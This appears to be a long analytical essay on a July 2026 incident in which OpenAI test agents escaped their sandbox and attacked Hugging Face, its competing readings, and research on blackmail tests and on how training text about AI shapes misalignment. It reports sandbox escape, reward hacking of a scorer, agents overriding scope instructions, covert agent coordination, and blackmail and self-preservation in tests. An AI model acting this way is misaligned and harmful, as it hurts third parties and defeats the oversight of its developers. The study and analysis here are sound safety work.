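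Todd attributes many of his own misses to a single mistake, not trusting that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so these misses are less independent than they look. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also found that median forecasts for that year were close to the results on most tests. The most dramatic forecast, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Todd still ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but its record so far covers things like test scores and revenue and doesn't show whether the biological weapons and drones in the scenario are realistic.

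Most of the forecasters whom Todd scored expected gradual change, which is usually a safe assumption, and were not dismissing anything as science fiction. Their record shows that even well-informed people have been poor judges of what AI would soon be able to do, so "that sounds far-fetched" is a bad reason to reject a capability claim. That reaction is a better reason to doubt large effects on the world, because most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now.

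None of the results that Todd discusses measures whether agents stay inside their sandboxes. Containment also depends on how people set up the environment and how the model tends to behave, and neither has to get worse as models become more capable. Mythos 5.2, for example, is more capable than Mythos 5 but left Anthropic's weakened sandbox far less often.

Hacking is the skill most directly relevant to containment, and it was the exception in Epoch AI's review. The median forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, was 20 percentage points too low. An engineer who relied on that forecast in early 2025 to design a sandbox for December's models would have underestimated their hacking ability.

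## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and its rival readings

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off, when many of the agents found a way out of the test environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for anything that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible and published a full report on 26 August. That day, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published a separate report on how the agents had behaved.

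Commentators have called the Hugging Face intrusion a machine rebellion, sloppy engineering, cheating, an advertisement, a hoax, a warning and the rise of a civilisation. Because they mostly agree about what happened, the incident is a good case for seeing how much of a reading comes from the evidence and how much comes from the reader.

### How the coverage changed

People compared the intrusion to films before anyone knew which model was involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system" running on an unknown model. One reader commented that this was "Literally the plot of terminator 2", and another replied "Terminator 3, but yeah." The third film is the closer match because Skynet doesn't become software on ordinary computers until then. Early news reports were drier. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal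 breach* (2026) described the intrusion as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and "an even more capable pre-release model". It described them as "hyperfocused" on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve protected data. It also disclosed that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported this, so anyone who read past the headlines could have known it from the start. But the incident also produced headlines about AI systems "escaping" and "going rogue", as Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* notes.

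More details came out slowly. Executives at other AI companies pressed for them, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July OpenAI added a few short points to its announcement, which Forlini (2026) contrasted with Hugging Face's longer account in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. One point changed the story considerably, because the "pre-release" model turned out to be a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, defends such corrections if they are dated, and argues that the real failure would be to change the claims silently.

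The reports of 26 August gave nearly all the details needed to assess such a claim. OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and they had no direct internet access. The software that blocks hacking requests was off, as were several other protections that OpenAI's customers get. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. METR and Redwood investigated the agents' behaviour, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's account.

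These reports also made the agents look clumsier and OpenAI more careless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the signs the company had missed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known about the attack while it was happening.

The coverage did not become calmer as the facts came in. That Fortune article still called the episode a "rogue AI incident", and the headline of Small (2026), *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*, also included the phrase "Pandora's Box Is Open". The most dramatic account, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, was based on the reports and appeared three days after them.

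### Six readings

By the end of August, commentators had interpreted the incident in at least six ways. Headline writers described it as machines going rogue. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blamed negligence, as did the mathematician Ann Dooms in a commentary for the Brussels university VUB. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, called it "specification gaming", another name for reward hacking. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, he added that OpenAI's warning about the model's abilities "conveniently serves as an ad for it!"

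Häggström's *Going rogue* reports that Hedvig Kjellström, a professor of robotics, suggested to a Swedish newspaper that the intrusion might have been a publicity stunt. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it a "warning shot". Patel wrote about secret AI "civilizations".

Each reading implies something that the reports could have contradicted:

| Reading | Held by | What would have counted against it |
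|---|---|---|
| Machines gone rogue | Headline writers | The agents kept to their instructions |
| Negligence | Khlaaf, Dooms | OpenAI acted on every warning and ran its usual monitoring |
| Specification gaming | Gkoutzis | The agents wanted something unrelated to the test |
| Publicity stunt | Kjellström, as reported by Häggström | The attack was real and Hugging Face knew nothing about it |
| Warning shot | OpenAI, Häggström | The behaviour depended on conditions that won't recur |
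| AI civilizations | Patel | The agents worked separately |

Only the reading of the intrusion as a publicity stunt can be rejected outright. The other five each fit much of the evidence, and they can all do so because they mostly address different questions.

### Did the models go rogue?

Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security, objects to the word "rogue" and considers the incident "just carelessness on the part of the engineers". He told Loughborough University that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". People gave them an objective, he said, put them in an environment that rewarded successful hacking and relaxed some of the normal controls, and the models pursued the objective further than anyone had expected. Buckley compares this to asking a dog to fetch a ball when somebody has left the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there,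 and nobody would say it had gone rogue. He thinks security professionals should take the models' ability seriously, but insists that capability is different from intent.

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, largely accepts Buckley's facts but calls the "didn't go rogue" framing "deeply misleading". He agrees that the models did not replace the objective they had been given. But the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, doesn't replace its objective either, and it destroys humanity because people are in the way or made of useful material. The thought experiment rests on the theory that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and access, and with nobody able to switch the machine off. A capable machine could pursue these "instrumental goals" ruthlessly for the sake of something trivial. Häggström argues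 that if "didn't go rogue" would also be true of a machine that killed everyone for paperclips, the phrase can't reassure anybody.

Buckley and Häggström use "rogue" in different senses. In films, a machine goes rogue when it acquires aims of its own and turns on its makers. A rogue trader, by contrast, breaks the bank's rules and hides the losses while still trying to make the bank money. Buckley denies that the models went rogue in the first sense, and Häggström points out that going rogue in the second sense can be just as dangerous.

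Later reports correct both sides of their late-July exchange. Buckley described "a system doing exactly what it was told to do". But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the instructions ruled out every method except the intended one, and that many agents acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits. The evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model writes while working through a problem. One reads "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The comparison with Buckley's dog and an open garden gate also fails, because the agents had to discover unknown software flaws to get out.

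Häggström wrote that the model was still trying to maximise its score, which is mostly right. Wijk and colleagues used AI software to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and it labelled 97 as wanting access to the program that scored the test or information about it. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The results also support Gkoutzis's reading, and they fit the theory of instrumental goals because 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords.

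But several agents ended their runs early to help others find out how the scoring worked, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four kinds of misbehaviour in the incident. One agent observed in its chain of thought that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Buckley said the models had no agenda of their own. This behaviour is the closest the reports come to describing one, and it developed from agents helping each other cheat on a test.

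The agents were also much worse at maximising than the paperclip machine. Within four hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any ExploitGym task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer, so they could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had got the answer as well, so they spent days looking for ways to fool a check that didn't exist. The attack on Hugging Face gained them no points. Their mistake made them more dangerous, because agents with accurate information about the scorer would probably have stopped on the first evening.

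The agents differed from film villains in other ways too. They showed little sign of a wish to survive, and in one message, an agent was asked to go ahead with an experiment only if it would accept "permadeath". When Hugging Face shut them out, one agent mistook this for an overloaded service and decided to wait. They went to great lengths to deceive the automatic scorer but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. However, in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no cases where an agent tried to alert a human, and between three and six where one considered it.

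### Negligence and misbehaviour

Khlaaf told an interviewer that "very basic engineering practices" could have "perfectly prevented" the incident. OpenAI's August technical report contains a lot of evidence for her view. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were behaving similarly, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down a shared server. OpenAI repaired it, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

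OpenAI already had software that reads chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though this estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident. Still, almost any monitoring would have been an improvement, since OpenAI did not notice the agents until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed their activity. By then the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

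The choice of test made matters worse. The ExploitGym paper had estimated that 30% to 40% of the test's programs can't be hacked in the intended way, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Agents with a task they could do mostly did it, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved before (93/198 against 7/700).

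"Perfectly prevented" is probably too strong. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through unknown flaws. But those flaws were in an internet-connected server that the agents could reach. Junade Ali of the Institution of Engineering and Technology told the Science Media Centre that hacking agents should not have had even this indirect connection. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise finds that the lasting lessons are "older than the headline", such as isolating anything that runs code and limiting what a stolen password can open.

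Negligence explains why there was a way out and why nobody noticed the agents using it. It doesn't explain why they used it after writing that they shouldn't. Khlaaf says that talk of rogue machines gives models "autonomy or intent" that doesn't exist, but one can leave open whether they have intentions and still ask why the same setting produced different behaviour in different agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents on the message board during the main attack joined it. A few refused. One of the refusals quoted by OpenAI reads, "Current board shows people gaining HF worker RCE, clearly unethical. We won't." (RCE means the ability to run one's own commands on somebody else's machine.)

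CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The formula for sandbox crossings multiplies the chance of an opening by the chance that a model uses it. Both were too high, the first because of OpenAI's engineers and the second because of the models' tendencies. If either had been zero, the intrusion would not have happened.

OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the second factor also depends on people. When the company gave models the standing instructions and software that its customers' versions have, their tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. Even that reduction might not have protected Hugging Face. A hundredfold cut applied evenly to the 700 attackers would have left seven, and one agent was enough to find the passwords that the others used.

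Khlaaf and Dooms both worry that calling the models rogue excuses OpenAI, but the models' misbehaviour does not excuse the company that trained them. During training, one agent gained access to a program it was supposed to recreate without seeing, and copied it. The training process rewarded this, which made similar cheating more likely. Such episodes support Dooms's view that OpenAI was rewarding the wrong things without seeing what the agents were doing. They also produce misaligned behaviour, so her explanation and OpenAI's are largely the same, though worded differently.

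### An advertisement or a stunt

For the intrusion to have been a publicity stunt, and not just a real event described flatteringly, OpenAI would have needed either Hugging Face's cooperation or a willingness to commit a serious crime against it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, named no model, rebuilt its compromised machines and reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI says its staff did not connect their agents with the intrusion until 20 July. The research prototype, which ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, would also have been an odd product to promote, since OpenAI has locked it away and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

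Häggström criticised the stunt theory in a Swedish magazine and quickly heard from people who defended it, including an academic computer scientist. He worries that some people are so sure that AI agents can't act outside their users' intentions that they will dismiss any evidence as lies. If the victim's own report is treated as part of the stunt, no evidence could count against the theory.

Gkoutzis's complaint is better supported. OpenAI's first announcement called the incident "unprecedented" and credited the models with "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It also encouraged other organisations to apply for access to such models to defend themselves, which reads like marketing. The August report is harder to read as advertising, because it describes ignored alerts and agents that gained nothing from the intrusion. Buckley's advice to separate the technical evidence from the marketing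 narrative applies to both documents.

The outside check was valuable but limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI agreed on the questions with them, supplied the data and could remove confidential details. The three of them had far too much material to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found no sign of deception in its reports but could not rule it out.

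### A warning shot

A warning shot does limited damage and shows that worse is possible. According to OpenAI, this one is evidence that without proper safeguards, capable agents can get around technical controls, work together without permission and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The term "warning shot" is apt, but it is convenient for OpenAI, which ignored several earlier warnings, that this one is addressed to "the world" as well as to OpenAI itself.

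OpenAI is also less sure about this than the phrase suggests. Its technical report calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. If that combination is unlikely to recur, the incident is a poor guide to the future. But none of the three conditions sounds very rare. People often ask for things that can't be done, companies are trying to make agents work for longer, and OpenAI trains its models to share work with each other. The lack of safeguards is the most unusual part, and also the part that a careless company could most easily repeat.

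Other disclosures that summer suggest that the incident belonged to a wider pattern, a question outside the scope of the METR–Redwood investigation. OpenAI found that its models had used passwords exposed on the internet to get into a few accounts during other tests. In an unrelated training run in May, agents had used exposed passwords to create a repository on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed the first three of its misconfigured hacking tests, the earliest from April, and AISI reported the exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations. According to Dubach, OpenAI also mentioned incidents involving AISI and the testing company Irregular, which it described as separate.

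The cases with Claude models are evidence that models will attack real systems during a test. These cases add little to the evidence that models can defeat a sandbox, because the models already had internet access. Häggström considers it exactly the wrong reaction to be reassured that such incidents are already common and nothing terrible has come of them. He asks how long it will be before a model gets into a hospital or a bank.

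### Patel's "civilizations"

On 29 August Patel published what he called a "plain English" account of the incident. In a post on X, he summed it up as "3 consecutive secret AI civilizations" that arose and "got wiped out", with the third taking over part of OpenAI (reproduced in Hurley, 2026, *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*). He called two of the most important agents Philip and Alexander, after the kings of Macedon.

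The next day the neuroscientist Anil Seth replied that Patel's summary was "dangerously misleading". He accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things", and thought this showed the need for much better testing and sandboxing, but he objected to describing the agents in human terms. According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, he feared that such language could distract people from the lax precautions and persuade some that the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights. The economist Christian Catalini added that the model "did not want to escape" and the agents "did not want to sacrifice themselves". He told people to look instead at the race between laboratories, which rewards speed over security.

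Patel answered that he would not hesitate to use the word "civilization" for an alien species that behaved like this. He saw no value in avoiding the language of intention when the behaviour is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

The reports support him on cooperation. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They set up mailboxes, let each other veto risky plans and eventually signed important messages to prevent impersonation. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, they found that nine had been working on tasks that originated with a single coordinator. In *Import AI 471*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the agents' communication and "selflessness" were the scariest parts of the incident.

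The word "civilization" leaves out how disorganized the agents could be, though. The first mailbox never received a message. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and treated their silence as consent. Another confidently predicted when the agents' machines would next restart, and was wrong. Agents overwrote each other's work and complained about it. Wijk and colleagues also warn that the AI software they used may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were, so Patel's reading depends partly on a summary that may have been biased in its favor.

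"Civilization" also suggests the wrong reason for the group's return. OpenAI erased every message when it rebuilt its server in early July, and a new board appeared within days. No record or tradition had survived on the server. The agents that started the new board ran on a model that OpenAI had been training while the old board was in use, and the training had reinforced the habit of leaving notes for other agents. Patel describes a new civilization rising from the ashes of the old one. Someone who accepted that description would look for hidden survivors instead of fixing the training.

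Dooms accuses OpenAI of encouraging this sort of language. In its August post, OpenAI did call the agents an "ecosystem" with "interesting and exemplary behaviors", but it also wrote that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". The host of This Week in Startups' *Are AI Agents forming "civilizations" or is this just a psy op?* (2026) went further than Dooms and called Patel's framing deliberate PR.

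The best defence of describing agents in human terms is that it helps people predict what they will do. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, compares this to saying that Amazon "wants" something, which is useful even though a company has no feelings. He argues that if we think of agents as broadly human-like, it is unsurprising that they formed a hierarchy, made sacrifices for the group and sometimes refused to cooperate, whereas if we think of them as mere programs, we need a new theory for each of these. But people both cooperate and refuse, so the comparison fits either outcome. To show that it predicts anything, somebody would have to write down beforehand how many agents would join an attack like this one, and I doubt that many people would have said nine in ten.

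The word "sacrifice" is a good test of how much human language to keep when describing the agents. They used it themselves, and one wrote "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW" to an agent with a large budget left. That agent gave up the rest of its run and a chance of passing a test it already expected to fail. "Sacrifice" makes this sound like a death, while "the process terminated early" omits that other agents had talked it into stopping. It is plainer to say that other agents persuaded it to end its run early so that they could learn how the scorer worked.

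## Fiction in the training data of AI models

Agents in the Hugging Face intrusion wrote to each other about "sacrifice" and "permadeath". They learned these words, like the rest of their vocabulary, from text that people had written, including novels, film plots, discussions of games and decades of stories about machines that turn on their makers. A film such as *The Terminator* may lead people to misread the result of a laboratory's test, and it may also change the result itself if a model trained on the plot behaves like the film's machines during the test.

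### The blackmail test of 2025

Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 with a system card that became known mainly for one test. Anthropic set the model up as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did this in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared the model's values and was more capable, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

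Anthropic had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting being replaced. According to the card, when the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% is therefore the model's rate of blackmail under conditions that would exist in hardly any office.

The headlines left most of these conditions out. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* sounds like a general rule, though the article mentions both the instruction and the forced choice. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) turned a propensity claim into a capability claim. Any model that can write an email can write a threatening one, so the ability itself was not news. The least accurate headline, Shibu's (2025) *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You If You Try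 to Shut It Down*, made a prediction about the reader, though the line directly below it mentioned that the model had to choose between blackmail and deactivation.

In June, Anthropic published a larger study of what it called agentic misalignment, covering 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Nolan called 79% the lowest rate, but VentureBeat gave a range of 65% to 96%, so 79% was probably the lowest only among these five models. Opus 4's rate had risen from 84% to 96% in a month although the model was the same, so the details of the scenario evidently affect the rate.

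In a more extreme scenario, the models could let a company executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most of them were willing to. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived", and the researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". VentureBeat wrote that the systems "deliberately chose harmful actions", which is close to the researchers' own statement that the models had "calculated it as the optimal path". A reader who saw only these two phrases would not know that the researchers had removed the harmless ways to succeed.

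### Anthropic's explanation

Companies train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. Post-training then uses far less data to turn the model into an assistant that answers helpfully and refuses harmful requests.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, a technical post Anthropic published in May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. The safety part of post-training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have spread from training in other skills, or post-training might have left a gap that the model filled with habits from pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats in which the model could only talk, so it had learned little about how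 to behave with access to a company's email.

The public version of Anthropic's post, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that a scaled-down version of the post-training, run on a smaller model, slightly lowered the rate of misbehaviour and then stopped making a difference. If post-training had been teaching the model to blackmail people, the rate should have gone up. In a related test, in which the model could sabotage cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. They suggest that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way an AI in such a story would act. In their view, the name Claude partly prevents this because post-training has associated it with good behaviour.

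The technical post says that the model "most likely" got its expectations about AIs from science fiction. Anthropic described the source more broadly as "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" in a statement on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. That could include research papers, news reports and forum posts. The Next Web (2026) told its readers that "Claude did what the stories said it would do", leaving out both "most likely" and the failure of post-training, which is the part of the explanation with the best evidence.

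Kutasov and colleagues added stories about well-behaved AIs to the model's training, and the misbehaviour declined. One would expect this if hostile stories were the cause, but good examples might have helped whatever the cause was. They did not test the role of fiction by retraining the model without it.

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. This only reduced the average rate of misbehaviour, across blackmail and two other tests, from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which an AI gives thoughtful advice to a user with an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. These conversations did not show an AI resisting temptation, so their success suggests that the model mainly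 lacked an understanding of why blackmail is wrong.

In another remedy that used fiction, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on many stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave. The model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without this training. Because it was trained on both kinds of text together, the stories can't be credited with the whole improvement. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were simply about a character who stays calm in a difficult conversation.

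Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but this is limited evidence of how the models would behave outside the test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in less similar situations. The test is also now famous, so newer models may well have been trained on text explaining that an AI which finds an affair in its inbox is taking part in an experiment. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments avoided this problem because the models they used had finished pretraining before the blackmail study came out.

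One case of a model picking up a role from text about misbehaving AI is well documented. The 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and others, in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights, used a fictional scenario involving a chicken producer called Jones Foods. About 150,000 transcripts from that study ended up in Claude Opus 4's pretraining text, without the instructions explaining that the scenario was invented. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes wrote as if it had a duty to Jones Foods, even when a user had only asked how it was. It seems to have adopted this role mainly when the prompt looked like those in the study. Anthropic looked for wider effects on the model's behaviour and concluded that these were very unlikely.

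### An experiment with the training text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different selections of text and compared how they behaved, which Anthropic had not done. They were testing for self-fulfilling misalignment, the possibility that descriptions of badly behaved AI make a model more likely to behave badly.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One version used this text unfiltered. For another, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI, or that described intelligent machines such as HAL 9000 in a negative way. This took out about 9% of the web text, which they replaced with more of the remaining documents. Two further versions used the unfiltered text plus about 1% newly generated documents, which showed AIs making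 a harmful choice in high-stakes situations in one version and choosing well in the same situations in the other. The generated documents looked like research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, passages of science fiction and film summaries.

The test had 4,174 questions. Each put the model in the position of an AI with two options, one of which was misaligned but useful to the AI, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the questions, and the new documents covered the situations in these. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

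| Training text | Situations covered by the new documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Badly behaved AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% |
| Well-behaved AIs added only at the end | 1% | 1% |

Removing text about AI led the models to make better choices, so ordinary writing about AI does seem to do some harm. But adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. Timing also mattered a lot. For the last two rows, the researchers added the new documents only in a short extra stage at the end of training. These models were trained on about a tenth as many of the new documents as the models in the two rows above, but their choices changed more.

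The unfiltered model's 45% is hard to interpret because a model that picked at random would score 50%. If a small model guessed on the 80% of questions it didn't understand and chose the misaligned option for a quarter of the rest, it would score 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% = 45%. The unfiltered model could therefore usually choose well when it understands the question. Guessing cannot explain the differences between the versions, but it makes 45% a poor estimate of how hostile ordinary text makes a model.

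Tice and colleagues then gave the models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with examples of well-behaved AIs added throughout. The benefit of the good examples therefore survived post-training. The model trained with bad examples throughout also ended up choosing better than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that post-training may more easily correct behaviour that a model has already encountered many times. Bad examples added late, however, left the finished models worse.

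These models are far smaller than the ones that companies sell, and roughly comparable to Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. They could answer multiple-choice questions but could not carry out long tasks with tools, so nobody knows whether they would have acted in line with their answers. Their post-training included none of the reinforcement learning that leading laboratories now use heavily, and its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse by people, not with deception or power-seeking by the AI. The researchers could afford to train each version only once. Applying the percentages to Claude or GPT would be a mistake. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, and earlier research cited in the paper suggests that tendencies from pretraining become harder to change as models grow.

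The experiment is also better evidence about the effect of writing on AI in general than about the effect of fiction. The filter removed news and research along with novels, so it's unclear how much of the drop from 45% to 31% is due to removing each. Tice and colleagues separately tested more than 5,000 public-domain stories with a kindly AI written in, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* whose hero has a "happy and steadfast" AI companion. These stories helped much less than documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, possibly because most of a novel is about things other than AI.

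Anthropic's stories worked better, perhaps because its models were more capable or because the stories explained the AI's reasons. If a kindly robot in *Huckleberry Finn* has little effect on a model, a hostile robot in an ordinary thriller may also have little effect. A forum post that explains step by step why an AI would deceive its makers could well influence a model more than *The Terminator* does.

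### Whether the model is only playing a part

If Opus 4 threatened an engineer because threats come next in that sort of story, a sceptic can say that it was only playing a part and the result means nothing. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) described language models as playing parts two years before the test, but it rejected the conclusion that what they do in those parts means nothing.

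Their account starts with how a chatbot works before post-training. The model receives a text that opens by describing a helpful assistant, and it continues the text with what such an assistant would plausibly say. The conversation can change which character the model plays. It may respond as a rejected lover if a user brings up a love triangle, or as a rogue AI from science fiction if a user threatens to switch it off. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened one user with blackmail and told another that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

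Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who has not settled on a character. They give the example of 20 questions, where a person picks an object and sticks with it, but a chatbot makes up each answer to fit the previous ones. If the player regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, when a chatbot seems to want to survive, that wish need not belong to a character that existed before the conversation began.

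They then warn against taking much comfort from this. A chatbot that can send email or use a bank account has real effects while playing its part, and someone it has tricked out of real money is no better off for knowing it was role-play. AISI's exercise has since provided an example, in which Mythos 5 attacked real people even though it tends to treat its targets as simulated.

I think this reply is right and refutes the sceptic's conclusion, but the role-play account may be an incomplete description of current models. Shanahan and colleagues described models before post-training, and acknowledged that the distinction between the actor and the part might not hold afterwards. The account has difficulty explaining the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They cheated on a test after training that had rewarded cheating, and that training explains their behaviour better than any film plot does.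 Kutasov and colleagues likewise do not believe that their own methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

Even if role-play makes an action no less harmful, knowing whether a model is role-playing helps predict when the action will occur. The main rival explanation is that the model avoids being switched off as an instrumental goal, because, like the imaginary paperclip maximiser, it must keep running to achieve its other goals. In a comment on Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, a science fiction writer argued that machines in novels resist being switched off because it is the reasonable thing for them to do. If so, a capable enough model would reach the same conclusion without having read any novels.

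The results support both explanations to some extent. The AI's name mattered, though a model calculating how to achieve its goals would have no obvious reason to act on it. Opus 4 also blackmailed the engineer in 84% of the runs where its more capable successor shared its values, though an AI that cared only about its goals would have little reason to resist that replacement. On the other hand, the rate rose when the successor's values were different, as one would expect if the model was reasoning about its goals. The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the question. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model argues that its decommissioning would end its ability to serve American interests, which is a calculation but also something a thriller villain would say.

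An experimenter could test whether a model is playing a part or calculating by giving it the same choice in a dramatic setting and in a dull one. If it is playing a part, most of the blackmail should disappear when the affair becomes an expenses error and the emails read like ordinary office correspondence. If it is calculating, the rate of blackmail should depend on what the model stands to lose. The Opus 4 system card provides a hint, reporting that self-preservation did not seem to affect the model's behaviour in more ordinary settings, such as AI safety research. Shanahan and colleagues also point out that a character could try to protect, for example, the hardware, every running copy of the model or just the current conversation. Role-play therefore predicts less consistent behaviour than a settled wish to survive would.

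The explanations also suggest different remedies. A developer who thinks the model is playing a part can try to give it a better one, as Anthropic did with its stories and the constitution. If the model is calculating, the developer has to change what training rewards. It makes sense to do both until somebody knows which explanation applies to a given model.

### Whether warnings add to the problem

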